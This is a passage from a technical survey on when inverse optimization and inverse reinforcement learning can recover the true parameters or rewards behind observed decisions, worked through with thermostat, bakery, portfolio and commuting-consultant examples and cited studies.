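The proof assumes that mixing two parameters leads to nearly the same decision as mixing the two decisions they predict, which makes the loss convex in θ. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a limit on the decision can break it. For example, if a driver charges min(θ, 1), then θ = 0.5 and θ = 2 lead to charges of 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, but the average parameter, 1.25, leads to a charge of 1. The assumption also rules out the products used in the NP-hardness proof.

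Low regret does not imply a correct parameter. Suppose it is always 70 degrees outside, the true parameter is (1, 2) and there is no noise. An algorithm that starts at (0, 4) or (10, −16) predicts every setpoint correctly, has zero regret and never changes its estimate.

In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the parameters did converge, because the inputs varied and much of the model was known. In the consumer experiment, the average loss approached the noise variance of 0.2083. In a second experiment, the algorithm learned two unknown transport costs in a five-node network from the producers' responses to changing demand, and the average loss approached the noise variance of 0.1667. Online updates were far faster than refitting the model to all the data. Using the KKT loss to choose starting values sped up the early rounds, and later updates removed the bias it introduced.

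### Fitting one objective to several

When people have several objectives but the analyst assumes only one, even the best-predicting parameter can be badly misleading. Dong and Zeng give an example in which people choose a point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Everyone wants both coordinates to be small, but people weigh them differently, so the efficient decisions are the two sides that meet at (0, 0). Suppose the observed choices are spread evenly over the outer halves of these sides. If the analyst fits a single nonzero linear cost, the best fit is (−1, −1), which implies that people want both coordinates to be large. Its risk is only about 0.04, because the third side of the triangle passes close to most of the choices. The cost (1, 1), which has the right signs, has a risk of about 0.86.

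Allowing for several objectives corrects the prediction, but the estimated parameter may still be wrong. In one of Dong and Zeng's simulations, people want as much as possible of three goods, and each good is a separate objective. From 20 noisy decisions, the method estimated three quite different objectives. All were mixtures of goods, including an equal mixture of the first two. Yet the estimated objectives had the same efficient set as the true ones.

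Dong and Zeng (2020) extend the online method to this setting in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*. They prove the same √T bound on regret, but only for an ideal version that uses the whole efficient set instead of a finite number of weights. They tested the practical version on 1,000 noisy decisions from the quadratic problem discussed earlier, with 41 weights. Over 100 repetitions, the error in the linear coefficients fell quickly but did not reach zero. In the run they examined more closely, the estimated efficient set almost coincided with the true one. They attribute the remaining error in the coefficients to the limited number of weights. Noise is another likely cause, since it pulled the estimates of the same coefficients away from their true values in the batch experiment.

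*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) applies the worst-case approach to problems with several objectives. It proves that the excess risk of its estimate tends to zero, which is again a result about the loss.

### Investors' preferences

In their other online experiment, Dong and Zeng simulated 1,000 portfolios of eight real stocks for investors who balance expected return against risk, with a different weight on return for each investor. They then used the algorithm to infer the expected returns of five of the stocks. The error in the inferred returns depended on the number of weights K.

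| K | 6 | 11 | 21 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in expected returns | 0.1270 | 0.1270 | 0.0420 | 0.0091 |

With 41 weights, the estimated trade-off between risk and return and the estimated distribution of investors' weights were both very close to the true ones. Good prediction accompanied good recovery here, but the conditions were favourable. The only noise came from rounding the portfolio shares to three decimal places, and the algorithm was given the covariance of the returns and the expected returns of the other three stocks. Without those three expected returns, adding the same amount to every stock's expected return would leave every choice unchanged, and doubling them all would change only the inferred weights.

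Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025) had less success with a more ambitious study, *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*. They tried to recover three preferences at once from simulated portfolios of ten assets: risk aversion, sensitivity to transaction costs, and a penalty on assets that do badly on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. They ran 100 trials of 100 decisions each, then a second set of simulations in which volatility or transaction costs suddenly rose.

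| Preference | Simulated values | Average error | Root-mean-square error | 95% intervals that contained the truth | The same, with market shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 1 to 10 | 4.33 | 5.38 | 0% | 32–39% |
| Transaction costs | 0 to 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.32 | 100% | 32–35% |
| ESG penalty | 0 to 2 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0% | 71–73% |

Cha and colleagues conclude that their method recovers transaction costs accurately and the ESG penalty partly, but that risk aversion is difficult to recover. The first conclusion overstates the method's accuracy, because an error of 0.32 is large for a quantity that never exceeds 0.5, and with market shocks about two thirds of the intervals missed the true value. Cha and colleagues also report that the utility lost by acting on the estimated preferences grew more slowly than the number of decisions, so here too the result about losses is reassuring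 although the parameter estimates are poor.

This may be partly due to the study's design. Cha and colleagues' identifiability theorem requires expected returns and covariances to vary enough to change which assets an investor holds, but their protocol draws both only once per trial. Their example with real fund prices does not resolve the question, because it fixes risk aversion at 3 instead of estimating it.

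## Detecting the ambiguity and reducing it

One way to test whether the data leave the parameter ambiguous is to fit a value for it and then search for the most different value that gives the same predictions.

Suppose all the thermostat records come from days at 70 degrees outside, the software returns θ = (1, 2), and θ₁ can be anything from 0 to 10. Every rival that also predicts 74 lies on the line θ₂ = 4 − 2θ₁, and the most distant one is (10, −16). Its distance from (1, 2), measured as the sum of the absolute differences between entries, is 9 + 18 = 27. If the records also include days at 80 degrees, when the occupant chooses the upper limit of 76, the most distant rival is (4, −4), at a distance of 9. If the records instead come from days at 70 and 72 degrees, there is no rival, so the distance is 0.

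### A search for the most distant rival

Dong and Zeng made this idea into a test for decisions that trade off several objectives under hidden weights. It has three steps:

1. Fit a parameter θ̂ to the recorded decisions, using K weight vectors.
2. Choose N′ weight vectors and compute the best decision under θ̂ for each. This gives N′ points in the estimated efficient set.
3. Choose K′ weight vectors and find the θ in Θ that is furthest from θ̂, among those under which every point from step 2 is optimal for at least one of the K′ weight vectors.

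The test value is the distance found in step 3, again measured as the sum of absolute differences. If it is above zero, Dong and Zeng conclude that the problem is not identifiable. They carry out the search by replacing the optimality requirement with the KKT conditions and adding a yes-or-no variable for each pair of a point and a weight vector. They recommend making N′ the largest of the three numbers, because generating points is easy, and K the smallest, because fitting θ̂ is the hardest step.

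They applied the test to their example of people who want as much as possible of three goods. The amounts cannot be negative, and they must satisfy x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 5 and x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 9. Every feasible choice that reaches at least one of these two limits is efficient. The table shows the value of one unit of each good under each objective, with each objective's values scaled to sum to one.

| Objective | Fitted values | Most distant rival found |
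|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.022, 0.022, 0.956) |
| 2 | (0.345, 0.345, 0.310) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.123, 0.123, 0.755) | (1, 0, 0) |

With 200 points and 200 weight vectors, the test value was 4.3089. Part of this comes from the order of the objectives, since the rival's first objective resembles the third fitted one. Pairing the objectives to minimise the total difference still leaves about 3.05, so the ambiguity is not just a matter of order. Everybody values the first two goods equally under the fitted objectives, whereas one of the rival objectives assigns no value to the first good and another assigns none to the second.

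### What the test can miss

The true objectives in this example value one good each. Listed in the order (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), they are 4.40 away from the fitted ones, further than the rival that the search returned. The search may have missed them because it uses sampled weights. A choice inside the flat face where the total is 5 is optimal only for someone who values all three goods equally, which under the true objectives requires weights of exactly one third each. If the 200 weight vectors do not include that one, the search excludes the true objectives.

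Sampling can also cause the search to miss a rival completely. Suppose the analyst has exactly fitted the first of Dong and Zeng's two quadratic problems, which have the same efficient set, and uses weights of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 in steps 2 and 3. In the first problem, a weight of 0.05 gives the decision (2.85, 3). The second problem gives that decision only at a weight of 0.06, which is not on the list, so the search rejects the second problem.

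The test also examines the fitted parameter rather than the true one, so it can miss an ambiguity. When a couple wanted 72 and 74 degrees and the records were a degree too high or too low, the analyst fitted a couple who wanted 71 and 75. If these are the only two candidates, the test value is zero because the other candidate's range does not cover all of 71 to 75. But the estimate is wrong, and the problem is not identifiable at the true parameter, because the range from 71 to 75 covers all of 72 to 74.

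Dong and Zeng treat any nonzero value as a sign of ambiguity. They do not calculate how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a rival, so it has no significance level. I would trust a positive value more than a zero, because a positive value comes with a specific rival. The analyst can compute that rival's efficient set with a finer set of weights and compare.

### Which remedies worked

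Dong and Zeng suggest three remedies: collecting more data, learning people's weights, and learning some of the parameters. In the first problem of their quadratic pair, knowing some of the parameters is enough if the analyst lacks only the two linear coefficients of x₂. The formula for x₁ then contains no unknown parameters, so the analyst can work out the weight behind any decision with x₁ strictly between 0 and 3, and then use the values of x₂ to find the missing coefficients.

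In the example with three goods, more data could not help because several sets of objectives have the same efficient set. Dong and Zeng then fixed two objectives at their true values, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and estimated only the third. They obtained (0.076, 0.076, 0.848) instead of the true value, (0, 0, 1). This remedy also failed, because any third objective that values each of the first two goods less than one-third as much as the third good produces the same efficient set.

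They recovered the third objective by combining 200 noisy decisions, two fixed objectives and known weights behind every decision. A short calculation shows why the weights matter. If the unknown objective is (a, b, c), with a + b + c = 1, someone who gives the three objectives equal weight values the goods in proportion to (1 + a, 1 + b, c). If that person's choice is inside the face where the total is 5, these three numbers must be equal, so a = b = 0 and c = 1.

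Dong and Zeng do not report what happens when the analyst knows the weights but none of the objectives. In this example, knowing the weights would not have been enough to identify the objectives. The simulated choices are spread over the two faces. A choice inside one face can come only from the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a choice inside the other only from (1/5, 1/5, 3/5). Both weight vectors give the first two objectives equal weight, so the data would determine the third objective and the sum of the first two, but (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would fit no better than (½, ½, 0) for both.

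The estimate can also use rough knowledge of the weights. For example, if investors are known to be risk-averse, Dong and Zeng's method can restrict the matches for their portfolios to weight vectors that put a lot of weight on risk.

### Informative situations

Information about the decision-maker, which shrinks Θ, and decisions made in new situations can both remove rivals, but neither is certain to.

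Knowing just the signs of the parameters can greatly reduce the ambiguity. The bakery's choice to buy 6 kg of flour from one mill and 4 kg from the other implies only that θ₂ ≥ 0 and θ₁ ≤ θ₂, so θ₁ could be negative. The directions of the compatible cost vectors span 135 degrees, or 45 degrees if the analyst knows that neither cost is negative. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* recommends adding such restrictions, especially when the records are very noisy.

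A new situation is informative only if the parameters not yet ruled out lead to different decisions there. After the second mill improved its flour, the bakery's two orders together showed that the ratio θ₂/θ₁ was between 1 and 1.5. Suppose the flour improved again, so that 1 kg replaced 2 kg of the old flour. The bakery would then buy as much as it could from the second mill at every ratio in this range, so the analyst would learn nothing from the order. If 1 kg replaced 1.25 kg instead, the order would show whether the ratio was above or below 1.25. Ten such changes, each chosen to halve the remaining range, would reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.0005.

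With many unknown costs, the best next situation is harder to spot. The method in the same paper draws a cost vector at random from the current compatible set and uses it to predict which constraints would be active in each of several candidate situations. Each prediction implies a cone of compatible costs. For each cone, the method finds the cost vector in the current set that lies furthest outside it, then picks the situation where this distance is largest.

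The paper tested this on simulated customers with a fixed budget, where the analyst could set the prices. When prices were chosen this way, fewer than 50 experiments gave the accuracy that random prices gave after 100. Outside a simulation, the analyst may not control prices.

Noise also affects which situations are most useful to observe. At 72 degrees outside, the thermostat parameters (0, 4) and (1, 2) predict setpoints of 76 and 75. At 66 degrees, they predict 70 and 72. This gap is twice as wide, so the analyst needs about a quarter as many days of observations to tell the two parameter pairs apart.

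Observing the same situation repeatedly cannot shrink the set of preferences compatible with the true decision, as Ahmadi and colleagues prove for linear costs, but it reduces noise and so helps the analyst find the right set. In the customer simulations with 100 products and the most noise, the corner of the feasible region that best fitted a new experiment sometimes contradicted the earlier experiments. Over 100 experiments, the median number of contradictions was 12 with 20 records per experiment and 4.5 with 250.

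### Rules for picking one parameter

If several parameters remain compatible with the observed choices and the analyst needs a single one, the analyst needs a rule for choosing it. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* picks the compatible cost vector closest to a prior guess, called the reference. Suppose the reference for the bakery is (1, 2). After the two orders, the closest compatible vector is about (1.23, 1.85), whose ratio of 1.5 is the highest the orders allow. If the reference is instead (1, 1.2), which is already compatible, the estimate is the reference itself. The paper also keeps the zero vector in the set, so that the analyst can recognise a very bad reference when the estimate is zero.

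In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) use the circumcentre as their estimate of the cost vector. This is the direction whose largest angle to any compatible cost vector is as small as possible. They measure an estimate by its regret, the extra cost, under the true cost vector, of acting on the estimate. If the true vector has length 1 and no two feasible decisions are more than 1 apart, regret is at most 1. They prove that the circumcentre gives the lowest possible worst-case regret in an arbitrary new problem. If the largest angle from the circumcentre to a compatible vector, α, is at most 90 degrees, that regret is sin α. For the bakery's two orders, the circumcentre has a cost ratio of 1.22, α is 5.7 degrees and the worst-case regret is about 0.10.

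Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose the incentre, the direction furthest from the boundary of the compatible set. Noise in the recorded decisions can shift that boundary, and the incentre is the direction least likely to become incompatible after a small shift.

With two costs, the circumcentre and the incentre both bisect the angle between the extreme compatible directions, but with three they can differ. Suppose the compatible directions form a small patch that is nearly a right triangle, with sides of 6, 8 and 10 degrees. The circumcentre is the midpoint of the longest side, 5 degrees from every corner. It minimises the largest possible angle to the true cost, but it lies on the boundary, where even a tiny error in the data could rule it out. The incentre is 2 degrees from every side but 6.3 degrees from the furthest corner.

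The incentre is also easier to compute than the circumcentre. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues formulate finding it as a convex problem, whereas even finding the largest angle for one candidate circumcentre is NP-hard in general. They also extend the incentre to noisy data that no single cost vector fits.

None of these rules adds evidence about the decision-maker. Their results can change with the analyst's choice of units and constraints, even when the observed order stays the same. After the bakery's first order, with non-negative costs, the second mill's cost is 2.41 times the first's at both centres. If the analyst had recorded the second mill's flour in half-kilogram bags, the same calculation would give 3.24. If negative costs were allowed, the centre would have a negative cost for the first mill.

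Besbes and colleagues also show that a policy that hedges well may not learn well. If an analyst acts on the circumcentre in every period and updates the compatible set afterwards, an unfavourable sequence of problems can cause substantial regret every time while revealing almost nothing new about the costs. They avoid this by replacing the compatible set with a simpler, slightly larger cone, which ensures that a decision with high regret also yields useful information. Total regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of periods.

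A similar convention can settle which decision the model predicts. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, note that several models are likely to explain the same data, and prefer a strictly convex one because it predicts a single decision for each input. Where the original problem allows several optimal decisions, they suggest adding a small quadratic term to the objective. This makes the prediction unique, but gives no reason to think that the decision-maker's own objective includes such a term.

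### Reporting a distribution

An analyst can report the whole set of compatible parameters, as Ahmadi and colleagues do, or a probability distribution over parameters, instead of picking one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) multiplies a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded decisions under each θ. Rescaling the product to total one gives the posterior distribution.

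The posterior has no formula, so the method draws samples from it. At each step, it proposes a small change to θ, solves the forward problem for every recorded input and compares the likelihoods of the old and new parameters. When the prior is uniform, it always accepts a change that improves the fit and sometimes accepts one that worsens it. It then uses the samples to build a credible region that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

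In 100 simulations of each setting, these regions contained the true parameter between 93% and 99% of the time. Their size depended strongly on the shape of the feasible region. In one comparison with 50 records, the typical spread of the posterior in each direction was 43 degrees when the feasible region had flat sides and 11 degrees when it was curved. With 1,000 records, it was 3.3 and 3.7 degrees respectively. The inputs varied in these simulations, so extra records added new situations as well as reducing noise. One run with 1,000 records and a flat-sided feasible region took more than 22 hours.

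When the situation does not vary, the posterior cannot separate parameters that give the observed choices the same likelihood. Suppose the occupant of the air-conditioned room has one of five possible parameters. With four of them, the occupant chooses 74 when it is 70 degrees outside, and with the fifth, 76. The noise is normal with a variance of 1. The table shows the probability of each parameter at the start, after 100 days at 70 degrees with an average setpoint of 74, and after another ten days at 72 degrees with an average setpoint of 75.

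| θ | Prior | After 100 days at 70 | After ten more days at 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 32% | 40% | 1% |
| (1, 2) | 24% | 30% | 71% |
| (2, 0) | 16% | 20% | 27% |
| (10, −16) | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| (0, 6) | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The days at 70 degrees rule out the fifth occupant, but the probabilities of the other four stay in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, as in the prior. Another thousand days at 70 would not change these probabilities, while ten days at 72 are enough to change their order.

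The same holds for continuous parameters. Let m be the setpoint that θ predicts at 70 degrees, and describe each parameter by m and θ₁. If every record comes from a day at 70 degrees, the likelihood depends only on m, so

posterior(m, θ₁) ∝ likelihood(m) × prior(m) × prior(θ₁ given m).

The data change what the analyst believes about m, but for any given m, the distribution of θ₁ stays as it was in the prior. In the Bayesian paper's linear example with a uniform prior, the posterior is constant over each range of cost vectors that predict the same decisions, and jumps where a prediction changes.

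The answer from a uniform prior depends on which quantity the analyst treats as uniform. Suppose the analyst knows that m is 74 and that θ₁ is between 0 and 10. If all values of θ₁ are equally likely, the probability that the occupant gives energy more weight than comfort (θ₁ > 1) is 90%. If instead all values of energy's share of the total weight, θ₁/(1 + θ₁), are equally likely, the probability is 45%. An analyst who reports either figure should report the prior with it.

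Repeated observations of one situation can be informative if the preference itself varies randomly, because they show how often the decision-maker makes each choice. The Bayesian paper also models this case, letting the objective vary a little between decisions. Suppose the difference between the two mills' costs, θ₂ − θ₁, varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one cent. If the bakery buys more from the second mill on 16% of days, the average difference is about one cent. This inference depends on the assumed distribution, and an analyst who did not know the standard deviation could recover only the ratio of the average difference to the standard deviation.

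## Same predictions now, different decisions later

Risk consistency holds for the distribution of inputs and decisions that produced the data. A risk-consistent estimate predicts about as well as the model allows on days like those in the record, but this guarantee does not extend to other kinds of day.

Some changes in how often each input occurs do little harm. If the model is correct and every best decision is unique, a parameter's excess risk is the average squared distance between its predictions and the true decisions. If no input becomes more than c times as common as it was, that average grows by at most a factor of c, so it still tends to zero as the original record gets longer. For example, if 10% of the recorded days were at 72 degrees and the rest at 70, and next year will be half and half, c is 5. But no finite c covers an input that never occurred, or a change in the decision-maker's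 own circumstances.

### Doubling the weight on energy

The thermostat parameters (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0) all predict a setpoint of 74 when it is 70 degrees outside. Suppose the price of electricity doubles, and the occupant's weight on saving energy doubles with it. The setpoint becomes

(76 × 2θ₁ + θ₂ + 70) / (1 + 2θ₁),

which is 74, 74.67 or 74.8, depending on the parameter. We can think of the price as a second input that had the same value on every recorded day. The record contains no information about what happens when it moves.

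Suppose the utility company keeps the price the same and pays the occupant a bonus for each degree of the setpoint. The comfort term has a coefficient of 1, so we can measure the bonus in units of comfort. A bonus of c per degree subtracts cx from the objective and raises the setpoint by c/(2(1 + θ₁)), which is c divided by the strong convexity constant.

| θ | Setpoint now | Weight on energy doubles | Bonus of 2 per degree |
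|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| (1, 2) | 74 | 74.67 | 74.5 |
| (2, 0) | 74 | 74.8 | 74.33 |

The occupants' responses to the two policies rank in opposite orders. The occupant who does not care about energy ignores the higher price but responds most to the bonus, because that occupant's objective is the flattest. No single parameter gives the weakest response to both policies, so the analyst can't make a cautious prediction for both by assuming one parameter. To bring the setpoint to 75, the company would have to offer 2, 4 or 6 per degree, depending on the occupant.

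*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds, much as the company sets a tariff and the occupant reacts. Recovering the follower's exact reward from one observed pair of policies can be impossible. The paper therefore looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses as the true one, but one pair can be too little even for that. The company has the same problem when all its records come from a single tariff.

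Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mislead. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this as a reason to look for the specific rewards that people face, rather than any rewards that fit their behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of a Tobin tax, a small tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an analyst has to know what investors want from trading as well as how they trade now.

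### Who is better off?

Judgements of welfare can be wrong even if everyone's behaviour stays the same. At a setpoint of 74, the discomfort term (x − θ₂ − u)² is 0 for the occupant with parameters (0, 4), 4 for the occupant with (1, 2) and 16 for the occupant with (2, 0). The first occupant is comfortable, while the third is four degrees too warm and tolerates it to save energy.

Suppose a landlord is considering paying the electricity bills, and θ₁ reflects only what the occupant pays. If the landlord paid, the three occupants would choose 74, 72 and 70, and their discomfort would fall to zero. The third occupant would benefit a great deal and the first not at all. An analyst who reported only the best-predicting parameter would give the landlord an answer that depended on how the software broke the tie.

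Comparing two people requires a further assumption. The model gives everyone's comfort term a coefficient of 1, so a squared degree of discomfort counts the same for everybody. Thermostat choices cannot confirm this assumption, because they do not reveal the scale of anyone's objective.

### One conclusion from many parameters

An estimate can be useful without recovering the true parameter, though these examples might seem to suggest otherwise. An analyst needs to know θ only as far as the answer to the question at hand depends on it, and Zheng and colleagues provide a way to measure this.

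They consider a decision x₀ that was optimal when someone made it and has stayed in force since. Conditions have changed, revising the decision is expensive, and the preferences behind it are unknown. For each parameter θ, they define the gap

Δ(θ) = E₁[f(x₀, u, θ)] − min over x of E₁[f(x, u, θ)],

where E₁ is the average over inputs under the new conditions. The gap is the expected cost of keeping the old decision instead of switching to the best one. Zheng and colleagues then compute the lowest and highest values of Δ(θ) over the compatible set, the parameters under which x₀ was optimal originally. The difference between the two, which they call δ_inv, measures how much the conclusion about the new setting varies between preferences that fit the old decision equally well.

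If the highest gap is within a chosen tolerance, the old decision is good enough under every compatible preference. If the lowest gap exceeds the tolerance, the decision needs replacing under every compatible preference. The verdict depends on the unknown parameter only when the tolerance lies between the lowest and highest gaps.

Suppose a building manager sets the thermostat to 74 for a season when the outdoor temperature is 70. Suppose also that the occupant's parameter is on the line θ₂ = 4 − 2θ₁, with θ₁ between 0 and 2. With a tolerance of 1, three changes in conditions lead to three different conclusions.

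| Change | Gap for (0, 4) | Gap for (1, 2) | Gap for (2, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature varies more but still averages 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep 74 |
| Temperature averages 72 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | Replace 74 |
| Weight on energy doubles | 0 | 1.33 | 3.2 | Depends on θ |

In the first row, the best fixed setpoint depends only on the average temperature, so 74 remains optimal for every compatible parameter. In the second row, the size of the gap and the best new setpoint both depend on the parameter, and the best setpoint can be anywhere from 74.67 to 76. But for every compatible parameter, the gap is now too large to keep 74.

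Zheng and colleagues report the same pattern in a linear problem with six possible decisions and three preference weights. The current decision was at a vertex, and 40.6% of all possible weight vectors were compatible with it. They set the tolerance at 0.005, or 2% of that decision's expected cost.

| Change | Range of the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Costs vary more, same averages | 0 to 0 | Keep |
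| Current decision costs 25% more | 0 to 0.088 | Depends on θ |
| Current decision costs 95% more | 0.084 to 0.335 | Replace |
| A rival decision costs 29% less | 0 to 0.099 | Depends on θ |
| A rival decision costs 76% less | 0.127 to 0.267 | Replace |

The larger changes have wider ranges than the smaller ones, but only the larger changes give a clear result. Their ranges lie entirely on one side of the tolerance, so the extra width doesn't affect the conclusion.

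The method requires only a risk-consistent estimate of θ. Zheng and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the estimated gap ends up within δ_inv of the true one. If the range of possible gaps straddles the tolerance, more data from the new conditions will not help, because two preferences that fit the old decision equally well give gaps on opposite sides of the tolerance. No test can then flag the harmful case more often than its permitted rate of false alarms. The analyst has to learn more about the preferences, for instance from decisions made in other settings, or raise the alarm threshold by an upper bound on δ_inv and accept that the test will miss some bad decisions.

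They also applied the test to a real plan, the Atlanta police's grouping of the city's 78 beats into six patrol zones, which was in force from December 2011 to March 2019. Zheng and colleagues assumed that the planners wanted to even out a weighted mix of response times and workload, and inferred the weight from the plan. Their monitor first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a standard detector of changes in the data raised one at every check. The replacement plan reduced workload imbalance by 43%, which suggests that the alarm was justified. The alarm's date is less certain, because the monitor used a single estimate of the weight throughout, and another weight compatible with the plan might have triggered it earlier or later.

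This approach requires the analyst to describe the new setting and to have the right form for the objective. If the decision-makers in the linear example cared about the worst outcomes as well as the average, greater variation in costs could have made the old decision a bad one. An analyst who publishes an estimate of θ for others also can't check every question they might use it to answer.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour over time

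Inverse reinforcement learning studies agents that make a sequence of choices, and it infers their rewards mainly so that those rewards can be used when conditions change. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, partly by chance. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. In this field, γ is the discount factor, which is below 1 and makes a reward in the next period worth γ times as much as the same reward now.

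Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that makes an observed policy optimal. Take rewards that depend only on the state, and list them as R. Let P₁ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, and Pₐ those under some alternative. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

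The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total discounted reward from each starting state. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. The condition is a set of linear inequalities in R, so the compatible rewards form a cone, like the costs compatible with the bakery's flour order, and this cone always includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

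To choose one reward from this cone, Ng and Russell suggested the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Whether such a rule is good enough depends on the purpose. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two purposes: to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a particular domain. Any reward in the cone that leads to the observed policy is enough for an agent that copies the expert in the expert's own surroundings, but not for a scientist who wants to know what an animal wants.

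### A unique policy with an ambiguous reward

Without further assumptions, several policies may be optimal for the same reward. Many researchers make the optimal policy unique by adding an entropy bonus, as in the earlier example of an agent under a safety limit. In each period the agent receives the reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Rolland and colleagues show that their results on such agents also hold if any strongly convex function replaces the entropy term.

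The reward remains ambiguous. Let V(s) be the total that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The optimal policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

so an action is more likely the more it offers in immediate reward and future prospects together. An analyst who watches for long enough learns the left-hand side, but not how the right-hand side divides between reward and prospects. Cao and colleagues prove that any division will do. For every function v of the state, the reward

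r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π the optimal policy and v the agent's expected total. No other rewards are compatible with π. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

Changing v is the potential shaping mentioned earlier, and it works like a refundable deposit. The agent pays γv(s′) on entering a state and gets v(s′) back one period later. After discounting, the refund equals the deposit, so the deposits cancel on every route and cannot influence the agent's choices.

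For example, a consultant spends each week at either the head office or a branch, and decides at the end of the week whether to stay or switch. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the consultant switches half the time from either place. With v = 0 everywhere, all four rewards are equal, and the consultant is indifferent between the offices and doesn't mind travelling. Now let v be 4 at the head office and 0 at the branch. Apart from a constant, the rewards become:

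| Place | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | 2 | 4 |
| Branch | 0 | −2 |

This second consultant values a week at the head office at 2, enjoys the journey to the branch and dislikes the journey back. The two consultants behave identically. But if they stopped caring about future weeks, the first would still switch half the time, while the second would switch 88% of the time when at the head office and 12% of the time when at the branch.

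### Conventions that choose a reward

Economists met the same problem in studies of repeated choices, such as when to replace a bus engine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the economists' standard model, in which random shocks to utility make choices vary, predicts the same behaviour as the model with an entropy bonus. Magnac and Thesmar described the ambiguity in 2002 and resolved it by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, usually at zero, which determines the rewards of all the other actions.

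Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because the model can still explain any behaviour it could explain before. That is true as long as the environment stays the same, but the anchor is a substantive assumption when forecasting under new conditions. If an analyst sets the reward for staying to zero in both offices, the second consultant's behaviour implies that switching is worth zero too. The analyst would then expect the consultant to keep switching half the time after losing interest in the future, when the true figures are 88% and 12%.

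Work since late 2025 has improved the statistics without removing this limit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one reward from the family of equivalent rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one by least squares and proves how quickly an estimate approaches it. More data brings these estimates closer to the chosen reward, which need not be the agent's own. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result to very general states and actions. It also identifies a second source of ambiguity, since the reward can take any value in situations that have probability zero under the optimal policy.

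Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from a learner's, and tries to split what it learns into a reward and a deposit-like term. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only log π, which the analyst could have estimated directly. The split is correct only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact solution. Assuming that the consultant's reward depends only on the office would lead the analyst to conclude that the consultant is indifferent, but that assumption rules out any reward or penalty for the journeys themselves.

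### What a second environment adds

Deposits cancel only for a particular discount factor and particular chances of moving between states. If either changes, rewards that were equivalent may lead to different behaviour, just as occupants who agree at 70 degrees disagree when the weather changes.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition for recovering the reward. Suppose the analyst observes two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or different chances of moving between states. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward, with an unknown v₁ for the first agent and v₂ for the second, and the two formulas must agree. They determine the reward up to a constant if the equations

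v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] for all s and a

hold only when at least one of v₁ and v₂ is constant. The remaining constant does not matter for behaviour, since adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice.

Rolland et al. turn this into a check that a computer can run. They put the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ in a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In the consultant's case there are four rows and four unknowns. Adding a colleague with the same rewards and a discount factor of zero gives the required rank of 3. If the colleague leaves the head office 88% of the time and the branch 12%, the table above is the only explanation of both people's behaviour, up to a constant.

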